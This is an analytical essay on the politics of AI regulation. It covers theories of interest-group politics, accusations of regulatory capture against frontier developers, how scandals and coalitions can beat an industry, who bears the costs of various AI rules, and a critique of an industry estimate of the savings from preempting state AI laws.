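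The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, is the example critics of AI regulation cite most. It applies to both small and large companies that process Europeans' data. According to ABC 17 News, profits fell by 12 per cent at small information technology firms and by 4.6 per cent at large ones. These figures support the claim that the same rules hurt small firms more. But large firms' profits fell too, so the figures do not show that large firms gained, and a company that expects to lose 4.6 per cent of its profits to a law has little reason to lobby for it. Profit figures also leave out the value of privacy to the public and the start-ups that nobody founded because of the rules. The GDPR is also a poor guide to a law that exempts every company below $500 million in revenue.

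### The case against AI safety rules

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies Yandle's theory directly to AI. In its account, the Baptists are the people who campaign about AI risks, many of whom it calls undoubtedly sincere, and the bootleggers are the established developers. The institute argues that competition gives these developers a motive, because a company that cannot keep its lead in the market might try to keep it through regulation. Quality-adjusted prices for generative AI models have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023, and five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with about ten more close behind. The established companies have already paid to organise politically, while the entrepreneurs who might compete with them are a latent group in Olson's sense, and many don't yet know that they belong to it.

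R Street makes a good case that large developers have a motive, but a motive is not evidence that they acted on it. R Street also argues that developers may join the debate for a different reason, to avoid an even more expensive law. A company with that motive would try to weaken the rules, as the blocking view predicts. R Street prefers private standards, insurers and rating firms to government regulation, but these could also favour established companies if those companies write the standards.

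Ball, a policy researcher who was then at the Mercatus Center and other organisations, doubts that developers are the main danger. He accepts that regulated firms often shape their rules, but notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for protection from competition in recent decades. He worries more about others whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers, doctors, financial firms and media companies. A central AI regulator would give them all one place to apply pressure, which he calls a "legal chokepoint". For example, they could ask it to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with that profession's work. The politics would then resemble Wilson's interest-group type. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

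Ball's objection applies best to a general regulator with wide powers. A law that only requires a few companies to publish their safety plans gives a bar association very little to use against a legal chatbot. Ball does want oversight of frontier developers. Under his proposal, government-authorised private bodies would certify developers who volunteer, and those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That protection would also be a concentrated benefit for the companies, so the scheme's value to the public would depend on how demanding the certifiers were.

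David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he thought was damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). By September 2026, Sacks had left his post, and the leading developers were calling for a slower pace of development. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted them to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he preferred product liability to a system of government approval. That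 preference fits his theory, since companies must pay for approval before they have sold anything, while liability costs them most when a product does harm.

### The opposite accusation

Other critics think that developers use safety to avoid regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety practices can steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Their main example is testing models for dangerous capabilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support their own promises about when they will add safeguards, but describe the science of testing as too new to write into law. When California was considering SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the newness of the field "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Research grants and partnerships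 with government institutes make the tests more credible, which strengthens the case for relying on companies' promises.

Yew and Judge give a similar account of open-source models, whose developers release them for others to use and modify. Google told European officials that open-source software was critical to innovation and should fall outside the AI Act, and the final law exempts some uses but not all. Yew and Judge do not claim that safety practices are ineffective, and even a test conducted honestly can be useful to a company that wants to avoid a binding rule.

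R Street agrees with Yew and Judge that safety arguments can serve companies, but it predicts burdensome rules that keep out competitors, while they predict voluntary standards that burden no one much. So far, the fight over SB 1047 fits Yew and Judge better. The bill would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies for a narrow class of models, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that large parts of the industry fought it hard. If the leading companies had seen the bill as valuable protection from start-ups, more of them would probably have supported it.

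### Telling sincere support from self-interest

Anthropic's defenders can point to the revenue threshold in SB 53. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill openly, and that Amodei said it would affect only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" doing so. The threshold is a good answer to the claim that the bill would crush start-ups, but it leaves open whether a developer might gain over rivals of its own size. A company that already publishes safety plans will spend little to comply with a law requiring them, while a competitor without them will have to build a new department. Salop and Scheffman's condition depends on this difference in cost, which a threshold for small companies does not remove.

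Some proposals would also place a heavy burden on their sponsors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes Amodei's latest plan as applying to all frontier developers, including his own company, Anthropic, and reports little enthusiasm for it elsewhere. One part would limit how quickly AI systems can help build their successors, and *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Accepting a delay before competitors must do the same is some evidence of sincerity. But it also means that a law would burden Anthropic less than it would a competitor with no such delay, and a limit on everyone's speed may suit whichever company is ahead.

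A rule can be good even if its supporters are clearly self-interested. A fire code that helps sprinkler makers, for example, still prevents deaths. In Macedoni and Weinberger's model, lobbying by large firms can produce stricter rules that reduce harm by more than a government concerned only with consumers would choose. Whether such rules are too strict depends on how well the government has measured the harm, and nobody has measured it well for catastrophic risks from AI.

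Motives are also hard to separate. Benson (2002) observes in *Regulatory Disequilibrium and Inefficiency* that people's beliefs about the public interest often follow their own interests, so an executive may sincerely believe an argument that is also profitable. A company's choices are easier to judge than its beliefs, especially when safety and profit conflict. A developer that mainly wants protection from competitors should lose interest when legislators exempt small firms, prefer fixed paperwork to costs that grow with its own sales or computing power, and resist rules that require more than it already does. A developer that mainly wants safety should keep supporting a bill after such an exemption, accept burdens that fall hardest on itself, ask for the same provisions in private as in public, and hold much the same position when it moves from second place to first. Anthropic's support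 for SB 53 meets only part of this test, because the version it supported spared smaller companies but also spared Anthropic the audits.

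## The view that the industry can be beaten

Carmakers in the 1960s were not the only industry to be beaten. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* describes entrepreneurial politics as an unexpectedly powerful force in the United States between 1966 and 1994. People who think AI developers could lose in the same way disagree about who would beat them. Some expect a policy entrepreneur to use a crisis or scandal to rouse unorganised people. Others hope for an alliance of groups that organised long ago for other reasons, such as unions, churches and child-safety campaigns.

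### An entrepreneur and a scandal

Wilson found it remarkable that entrepreneurial laws pass at all, given how easily opponents can stop a bill. He thought a successful entrepreneur has to rouse public feeling, usually by exposing a scandal or using a crisis. The entrepreneur also has to tie the bill to something almost everyone values, such as health or clean air, and put opponents on the defensive, for example by accusing them of letting motorists die. Sympathetic reporters, writers and congressional staff spread such accusations.

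In a podcast interview, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann, 2026), the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee describe how a scandal helped pass Dodd-Frank, the bill to tighten financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Republican senators were blocking the bill in 2010 when Carl Levin, a Democrat who chaired an investigations subcommittee, subpoenaed emails from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The bank handed over about two million, expecting that nobody would get through them. Levin's staff did, and found employees using an obscenity to describe an investment that the bank was selling to its own clients. Levin read the phrase out at a televised hearing. The Republicans still disliked the bill, but they did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television, and their opposition collapsed within days. Few viewers could have explained the investment,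 but they could all understand that the bank had sold its clients something its own staff despised.

A scandal helps supporters of regulation most when a bill has already been drafted. In 2013, lobbyists were filling the draft of the GDPR, the European privacy law, with exceptions. Then Edward Snowden revealed how closely technology companies had worked with American and British intelligence agencies. The European public was angry, and politicians made the draft much tougher. In the United States, officials who wanted a privacy law did not have a bill ready until much later. By then, the administration was trying to repair its relations with technology companies, and the bill failed.

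Public attention matters so much because companies have the most influence without it. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Many workers can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the public rarely follows the rules that govern them, so parties and legislatures mostly leave the subject alone and organised managers get to make the rules. Culpepper attributes the managers' influence to skilled lobbying and legislators' deference. He puts less weight on campaign donations, as do most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. Legislators find it much harder to keep deferring when an issue has high *salience*, meaning that the public pays attention to it and it sways votes.

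Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000), a study of American lawmaking since the Second World War, found that when businesses unite behind a position, they lose in Congress unless the public agrees with them. The issues that unite them, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also get the most media coverage, so voters learn enough to hold their representatives to account. A frontier safety rule doesn't usually unite businesses, because it affects a few companies and most others have little reason to care, so the fight over it could easily get little public attention. Smith's finding suggests that developers take a risk if they recruit other businesses, because more people notice a bigger fight.

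### How much a scandal changes opinion

*In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler 2026) tested whether a scandal changes what people want from technology regulation. In March 2023, the researchers surveyed people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ten days later, they invited the same people back to read one of two articles. One described how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained private information on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The other was a neutral piece about a retailer, such as Office Depot or Carrefour. In all, 3,986 people completed both surveys.

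In all four countries, people who read about the scandal wanted more regulation of technology companies than those who did not. On a five-point scale, the difference was 0.32 points in the United States, where the researchers had expected no effect, and 0.10 in the United Kingdom. Readers also said the issue mattered more to them personally. The left and the right reacted about equally. The share of strong supporters of regulation rose from 36 to 50 per cent among centrists and conservatives who read the article, and from 53 to 63 per cent among progressives who did.

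Those last figures compare the same readers before and after reading, without subtracting any change among the people who read about a retailer. Participants also answered just after reading a long article on the subject, whereas ordinary voters come across a scandal among other news and have months to forget it before an election. The experiment is good evidence that a scandal can win over people on both sides of politics, but not that they will still care when a legislature votes.

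Culpepper and Lee also found that stories about individual victims were, for the most part, no more persuasive than a plain account of what the company had done, although Lee had expected them to be especially persuasive. Wilson's advice to find a villain may therefore serve campaigners better than the common advice to find a victim.

Culpepper and Lee think opinion moved because technology regulation is a "hard" issue, on which most people have no gut reaction and the parties have not taken clear sides. On an "easy" issue such as abortion, people already know what they think. Climate change has become an easy issue in the United States. When Culpepper and Lee showed people reports that Exxon's scientists had predicted global warming decades ago, British, French and German readers and American Democrats wanted more climate regulation, but Republicans' views hardly changed.

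Even a hard issue can split the public if media outlets explain it in different ways. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Americans of both parties agreed that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was guilty of fraud, but they disagreed about what had allowed it. A review in the British magazine Prospect of Culpepper and Lee's book reports that 31 per cent of Democrats and 14 per cent of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation. The figure was 42 per cent among Democrats who first heard the news from a left-leaning source and 12 per cent among Republicans who relied on right-wing outlets. The reviewer asks whether scandals that unite the public are already a thing of the past. An AI disaster would therefore have a better chance of leading to a law if it happened before the two parties had settled into opposite positions on AI.

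### Winning by seeming legitimate

Weakly organised people can also win without a scandal. Trumbull (2012), in *Strength in Numbers*, argues that their main problem is persuading legislators that their aims are more legitimate than the industry's, and that organising matters less than Olson's readers suppose. They persuade legislators by forming what he calls "legitimacy coalitions" with activists, regulators and part of the industry. Each coalition forms around a story that links its demands to a wider public interest, such as protection from harm or access to useful goods. He uses this idea to explain why industry has had less influence than people think over European farm policy and US drug policy.

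A reviewer of the book in *Political Science Quarterly* accepts that diffuse interests win more often than a simple economic model predicts, but objects that Trumbull overlooks how much Olson said about the large groups that do form. The reviewer, who had often heard Olson discuss the question, thinks ideology and social connections, as well as selective incentives, can hold such groups together.

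Trumbull's theory has awkward implications for AI. A coalition of safety campaigners, regulators and one cooperative developer would be hard to distinguish from Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. Developers can also argue that a strict rule would deny a cheap tutor or medical adviser to people who cannot afford a human one, and many legislators will find that argument as legitimate as a warning about catastrophe.

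### Groups that already exist

An alliance of existing groups does not have to organise the public from scratch, because unions, churches and professional associations solved Olson's free-rider problem long ago. If their leaders decide to take on AI companies, they can use the staff, mailing lists and money they already have.

In the invented example of a $50 million campaign, none of the 100 million households had a financial reason to contribute even 50 cents. Suppose 25 million of them include someone who pays dues to a union, church or similar group. The groups' leaders can fund the whole campaign by spending $2 of those dues per household. A member who would rather free-ride can save the $2 only by leaving the group and giving up whatever made membership worthwhile. The other 75 million households pay nothing, but the campaign still goes ahead as what Olson calls a by-product of the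 groups' existing work.

The alliance could also match the industry on most of Callander's four sources of political power, though the industry would still have more money. Unions have many members. Child-safety groups have a message that few politicians want to oppose, and well-known artists can get it into the news. People who object to a new data centre live near the site, so they bring votes in places where AI companies employ hardly anyone. Populists on the left and right have large audiences.

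Parts of this alliance already work together. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026, a coalition that included progressives, labour unions, faith groups and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon issued a joint declaration of 34 principles on AI. Its subjects include human control, the concentration of power and corporate accountability. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* describes a letter in which conservative groups asked Trump to require safety tests before developers release frontier models. Bannon signed it, and so did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for AI regulation for years. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. It urges at least part of the AI safety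 movement to go to town halls, unions and churches, and suggests the concentration of power as common ground.

The letter is the better evidence for frontier safety, because it calls for a specific rule. But signing a letter or a declaration requires little sacrifice, and neither document shows what the signatories would give up to get such a rule.

### What the alliance cannot trade

In *The Flood* (2026), Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, describes the alliance that formed to defend state AI laws as almost impossibly broad. He thinks this breadth makes it very good at stopping bills and bad at negotiating them. Its members can oppose the same bill for different reasons, but to support one they have to agree on what to accept in return. He argues that they would give up very little, and that most of them, including the unions, child-safety groups and populists, would never accept preemption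 in exchange for a narrow set of frontier safety rules.

A group in the coalition that worries mainly about catastrophic risk might gladly give up a hundred state laws on other subjects for one strong federal law on frontier models. A child-safety group that spent years getting some of those state laws passed would lose most of what it had won and gain a rule it had never asked for. The first group would then have to choose between the federal law and its ally.

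Leicht thinks safety groups have already made this choice. When two members of the House proposed a draft that combined frontier safety rules with preemption, leading safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against its Democratic sponsor that did not mention the safety provisions. He doubts the draft would have passed anyway. He worries more about how the groups' response affects politicians who care about frontier safety but disagree with the alliance about jobs, copyright or privacy, and who may now expect an attack if they propose a compromise. He fears the movement's champions will end up acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat". Leicht admits he liked the draft, and calls the groups' strategy reasonable in itself, since they expect growing public concern to bring them a better offer later.

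He also reports a reply that he takes seriously, which is that Democrats will lead any effort to regulate technology, and no Democrat can win an election or build a majority against labour, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once. By this argument, a safety movement that stayed narrow to keep its freedom to bargain would have no leverage.

Leicht answers that this overrates what more money can do in head-on political fights. He prefers many separate safety organisations, each able to speak to a different political camp, to a single alliance. He adds that a bill in a divided government needs 60 votes in the Senate, so it has to make sense to Republicans as well. That is a good reason to want more than one kind of safety group, but it does not fully answer the reply. The bill would also need Democratic votes, and many of those Democrats need the unions. Leicht's approach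 works only if such legislators can vote for a deal that their allies dislike, which is easier when the allies are indifferent than when preemption threatens the allies' own laws.

A larger package might avoid the conflict by giving every member of the alliance something. But it would also give many more companies a reason to oppose the bill, since rules on jobs and children affect businesses that never train a frontier model. If Smith is right, a bill can survive united business opposition when the public supports it, but the frontier safety rules would then depend on the popularity of the rest of the package.

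### After the law passes

*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) examines which American reforms survived among those that served the general public at the expense of organised interests. Patashnik found that the lasting reforms destroyed the old "policy subsystem", the institutions and interest groups that had grown up around the previous policy, and gave new groups a reason to defend the change. Airline deregulation did both. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) recounts that it abolished the agency that had defended the old system and bankrupted the airlines that had benefited most from that system. It also brought in new airlines that owed their existence to the reform, and companies invested in routes that made sense only under the new rules.

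Most of the other reforms in the book did worse. Congress repealed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 16 months after passing it, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Sustaining Health Care Reform*. A reform can also fail while it remains law if later policies defeat its purpose, which Patashnik calls "smothering". His verdict on the 1990s reforms of government purchasing was mixed. They won over career staff and attracted new suppliers, but the old interest groups survived, and members of Congress still had more to gain from exposing scandals than from good purchasing. Kelman, who had helped lead those reforms, agreed.

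A frontier safety rule would be harder to protect than airline deregulation. Deregulation removed a barrier, and competition then ruined the old airlines without further action by officials. A safety rule leaves the developers in business, and it works only as long as someone enforces it. Dodd-Frank is a closer parallel. Three years after it passed, Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) wrote in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that the power of such reforms to change politics was "contingent, conditional, and contested". In 2018, Congress exempted more banks from some of the law's requirements. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023. Culpepper expects this kind of erosion after any scandal.

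California's privacy law shows one way the industry can be beaten. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, collected signatures to put a privacy measure on the 2018 ballot. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, legislators expected the measure to pass, so they enacted their own privacy law, which they could amend later. Technology companies soon tried to weaken it. In 2020 Mactaggart went back to the voters with a measure that the legislature could strengthen but not weaken, and about 56 per cent approved it. The companies then promoted milder laws in other states, starting with Virginia, to keep California's from becoming the national standard. Mactaggart's success depended on a ballot procedure that does not exist at the federal level, and on his own wealth and continued interest after the scandal had left the news.

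Another remedy is to write a law that gives some groups a reason to defend it. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complain that analysts usually ask whether a policy can pass and seldom whether it will build support afterwards. In AI, the supporters might be auditors, testing companies and insurers, or developers that have already paid to comply and want their rivals to have to comply too. They would have a concentrated interest in keeping the rule, so it would be more likely to last. But auditors are unlikely to report that audits are useless, and all of these groups would defend the rule whether or not it made anyone safer.

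An alliance of existing groups has an advantage here over a lone entrepreneur, because its members keep their staff after public attention moves on. Each member will mostly watch the parts of the law that concern it, however. A union, for example, will notice if an agency relaxes the rules on automated dismissals but may well miss a change in how developers must test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

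### The rules each route would produce

The two routes should lead to different laws as well as different chances of passing one.

| | Entrepreneur and scandal | Alliance of existing groups |
|---|---|---|
| When rules pass | Suddenly, after a shocking event, if a bill is ready | When the groups have enough votes and no member has to give up its main aim |
| What the rules cover | The harm in the news | Children, jobs, creative work and data centres |
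| Frontier safety rules | Strict if a frontier model caused the harm, otherwise weak or absent | Present if they cost the other members nothing |
| What happens later | Exemptions grow as attention fades | Members defend their own provisions first |

The entrepreneur's route is especially hard for catastrophic risks because the worst disasters have not happened. An entrepreneur has to campaign on a near miss or a smaller harm, and the resulting law will tend to address that harm. If the scandal is that a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice, legislators may well require age checks and warnings, which would do little about a model that can attack a power grid. A well-prepared entrepreneur could add frontier safety rules to the same bill, but would have to explain why they belong there.

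Wilson's account would look much weaker if a frontier model caused serious harm and Congress did nothing for a year, despite having a bill ready and outrage in both parties. Leicht's objection would fail if unions or child-safety groups accepted the loss of state laws they valued in exchange for strict audits of frontier developers. If they keep refusing such deals but later win a federal law that includes the audits, the safety groups will have been right to wait.

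## Who pays and who gains under different AI rules

People disagree about who would win a fight over AI rules partly because they disagree about who would pay for them. People who expect the industry to block safety rules assume that every leading developer would lose money from them. People who think the rules would serve the largest developers assume that smaller rivals would lose more. Those who think the industry can be beaten expect ordinary people to notice a danger or loss they currently ignore. Each assumption fits some AI rules better than others.

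The table sorts seven kinds of rule by what the people involved are likely to expect to gain or lose when a legislator first proposes each one.

| Rule | Who pays | Who gains | How sure they can be of gaining | Wilson's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety rules | A few frontier developers | Everyone, including foreigners and future people | Hardly at all, since the gain is a lower chance of disaster | Entrepreneurial |
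| Ban on state AI laws | Residents whom those laws protect | AI developers and businesses that use AI | Very sure, since existing duties disappear | Client, or interest-group if the laws' supporters organise |
| Copyright duties on AI training | AI developers | Publishers, record companies, authors and artists | Fairly sure, since they can charge for their work or withhold it | Interest-group |
| Limits on automating jobs | Employers, and customers through higher prices | Workers who hold those jobs now | Sure for as long as they keep the job | Interest-group, or client if customers pay |
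| Limits on data-centre sites | Builders, AI companies and towns that lose tax revenue | People who live nearby | Very sure if the project dies | Interest-group |
| Child protection for chatbots | Chatbot companies, and adults who face age checks | Children and parents | Unsure for any one family | Entrepreneurial |
| General disclosure duties, such as labels on AI images | Many businesses, a little each | Anyone who sees the labels | Sure of the label, unsure that it helps | Majoritarian |

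The same developers pay under several of these rules, but they face very different opponents. A record company knows which songs it owns and roughly what it would charge for them, so it can work out whether a copyright campaign is worth the money, but nobody can make that calculation for a frontier safety rule. Child protection falls between the two. Most families will never know whether a rule helped them, but parents whose child was harmed can testify against a particular company. Their testimony gives a policy entrepreneur the villain that Wilson thought a campaign needed.

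### Why the benefit of frontier safety is so diffuse

The pollution rule in the OpenStax example was worth $10 to the average American, while a frontier safety rule only slightly lowers each person's chance of harm.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that an AI disaster killing a million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and that a rule halves this chance. On average the rule saves 500 lives a year. Spread evenly over 8 billion people, it cuts each person's yearly risk by about 1 in 16 million. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if Congress passes the rule, about 480 of the 500 people saved will be foreigners. If the disaster would otherwise have happened decades later, many of the people the rule saves have not been born yet. Neither foreigners nor future people can vote for the legislators who protected them or give money to their campaigns.

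Voters would also be unable to see the rule working. It would raise the chance of getting through ten years without such a disaster from 99.0 to 99.5 per cent. The decade will almost certainly look the same either way, and opponents can cite every quiet year as evidence that the rule was unnecessary. Nobody will ever be able to name a person whom a frontier safety rule saved. Car safety laws have diffuse benefits too, but crashes are common enough for officials to compare deaths before and after a law, and some drivers survive a crash knowing what saved them.

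Some of the harm these rules aim to prevent falls more heavily on particular industries. If a rule makes models less useful to hackers, banks and electricity companies gain directly, and they already have lobbyists. The same bill may therefore attract more organised support if its sponsors present it as protection against cyberattacks than if they present it as protection against human extinction.

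### The claim that costs are diffuse too

Opponents of AI rules reply that the rules hurt everyone by slowing innovation and raising prices. A coalition letter from Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market campaign group, supports temporary federal preemption to strengthen innovation, protect consumers, promote competition and safeguard national security. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65 per cent of small businesses worry that conflicting state and local AI laws will raise their legal and compliance costs. He also cites a projection that one Californian rule on algorithms will cost businesses more than half a billion dollars.

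These examples mostly concern rules on how businesses use AI in fields such as hiring, lending and health care. Those rules apply to thousands of companies, while a frontier safety rule applies to far fewer and would affect small businesses only through the price they pay for AI.

That indirect cost could still be real. In the invented example of five developers that each face a cost of $200 million, suppose they raise prices enough to pass the whole $1 billion on to their customers. Each of the 100 million households then pays $10 for protection worth $30. Costs and benefits would both be diffuse, so the rule would fall under majoritarian politics. But a household won't lobby against a $10 cost or for a $30 benefit. The developers would still lobby, because they have to spend the money first and can't be sure that competition will let them recover it. The claim that everyone pays gives them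 a respectable public argument, as the Baptists did for the bootleggers.

A long delay would be more serious than a higher price. If a safety rule postpones an AI system that would have helped find a new medicine, patients suffer. Nobody can identify those patients, but the case for frontier safety also rests on people nobody can identify, so its supporters cannot dismiss such losses as speculative. The harm depends on how much a particular rule would slow development.

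### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive, has estimated the diffuse cost of state AI laws. In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, argues that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

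Cheaper government contracts account for $39 billion of this. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He assumes that workers who use AI are 15 per cent more productive and that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 per cent. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of 3 per cent, which is worth $39 billion. The multiplication works only if 20 more of every 100 workers start using AI. If 40 of every 100 already use it, a 20 per cent rise adds only eight, and the saving falls to about $16 billion.

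The other $561 billion is tax revenue. Wagener starts from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035. That comes to $659 billion in 2035, with smaller amounts in earlier years. He assumes the government will collect 17.3 per cent of the added GDP.

Wagener wrongly credits preemption with all of this gain. He compares an economy that has preemption and all the forecast benefits of AI with one that has neither, which assumes that AI would add nothing to GDP if states could regulate it. Yet in the same article he says only that adoption would slow without preemption. If preemption increased the gain by 20 per cent, the figure he uses for contracts, the extra revenue would be about $112 billion.

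The forecasters also expected AI as a whole to reduce federal deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, but they warned that it was premature to project such effects. CCIA relied on their forecast, but its estimate for a single law is 1.5 times their estimate for all of AI.

Wagener had produced a smaller figure six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025).

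| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Savings on contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra GDP | $120 billion every year | Rising to $659 billion in 2035 |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | $600 billion |

Although Wagener had become less optimistic about productivity, the total more than doubled, mainly because he now let the extra GDP build up from year to year. That change is reasonable, and his forecast for AI itself may be too low. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes a Yale model in which federal revenue in 2030 barely changes if AI raises growth slowly but rises by $216 billion if it raises growth rapidly. CCIA's figure for that year is $47 billion. The estimate fails because of the share it assigns to preemption, which no forecast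 of AI's benefits can settle. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the savings rest on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

CCIA also counts the 131 AI laws that states enacted in 2025, but it doesn't estimate what any of them costs or the value of what they protect. It suggests the savings could pay for a $2,500 "AI dividend check" for every adult citizen. This is an unusually direct version of the public-service defence that Wilson expected in client politics.

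### What companies and other groups tell governments

Formal consultations offer better evidence of what companies want than estimates like this one. In early 2020, the European Commission consulted on the ideas that later became the EU's AI Act and received 1,216 responses. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) removed responses from anonymous respondents, private citizens and organisations outside the EU, which left 505. About 40 per cent of these came from companies and business associations, and the rest from universities, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), unions and public authorities.

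Respondents rated six concerns about AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The researchers averaged each set of six and used regressions to compare types of groups.

| | Concern about AI | Support for strict requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
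| Universities and research institutes | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Unions, public authorities and others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and wanted laxer rules, as the blocking view predicts. But they still rated the requirements as important on average, so the disagreement was over how strict the law should be. Companies with more to lose from regulation also seem to have supported it less. Tallberg and colleagues found a wider gap between business and other groups in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. On a ten-point index of sector strength, businesses' predicted support for strict requirements fell from about 4.4 at the weakest end to 4.1 at the strongest.

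Technology companies wanted rules about as strict as other businesses did. They averaged 4.06 and other businesses averaged 4.22, a difference small enough to be chance. If everyone had expected AI developers to bear most of the cost, the technology companies should have stood out. One possible reason they didn't is that the Commission's plans also covered companies that use AI, so banks and manufacturers expected to pay as well. However, the sample included only about 50 technology businesses, and it is easy to call a requirement important before anyone has written it down. The consultation also closed more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, when few people were thinking about frontier models.

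*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence that people send to US regulators. Anyone may comment when a federal agency proposes a rule or requests information. The researchers collected comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests from ten agencies, used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, and compared commenters after adjusting for comment length.

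Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as individual businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the fear that industry captures regulators by supplying most of their technical information. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the serious argument to the groups that represent them, as Olson would expect of an industry that has already paid for an organisation.

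The study counted citations, but a company can tell a regulator something important about its own models without citing anything, including in the private meetings that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described.

Members of the public do write to regulators about AI, but most of them send only a paragraph. The researchers began with 13,698 comments and dropped 10,452 as too short to contain much substance. Individuals had sent about 80 per cent of those. Businesses were the largest group among the 2,664 comments that remained, with 709.

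### When a diffuse cost becomes a concentrated one

Data centres use so much electricity that they raise prices for other customers. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to make sure enough power stations will be available, and customers cover the cost. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the grid's independent monitor, attributes $29.4 billion of the charges from the last four auctions to data centres. In the first half of 2026, their demand added $11.11 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. At that rate, a household that uses ten megawatt-hours a year would pay about $111 more if its supplier passed on the full increase.

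Few people will campaign over $111, so some states employ someone to object on their behalf. Lapp (2026), who represents Maryland's utility customers, told PJM that they were bearing $2 billion of the cost of new power lines built overwhelmingly for data centres, although Maryland has few of them. Small costs can also influence elections if voters know whom to blame. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how electricity bills became a contentious issue in the elections for Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities. In November 2026, Democrats won control of the commission for the first time since 1996.

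People who live beside a proposed data center have much more at stake. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists their worries about noise, water, land and pressure on the local grid. There may be only a few hundred such households, few enough to form what Olson calls an intermediate group. They also know which council will decide and when.

Local opponents of data centres have organised quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes, reports in *Q1 2026* (2026) that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in those three months. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives 45 projects worth $68 billion for the next quarter. Many of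 these projects are only delayed, and companies may still build them.

Cancellations are stronger evidence. McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double* that community opposition ended 16 projects worth an estimated $64 billion in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments stopped 11 of them, and developers withdrew the other five. On 3 November 2026, voters considered 41 local measures on data centres and, by Trapnell's count, favoured restrictions in all but one.

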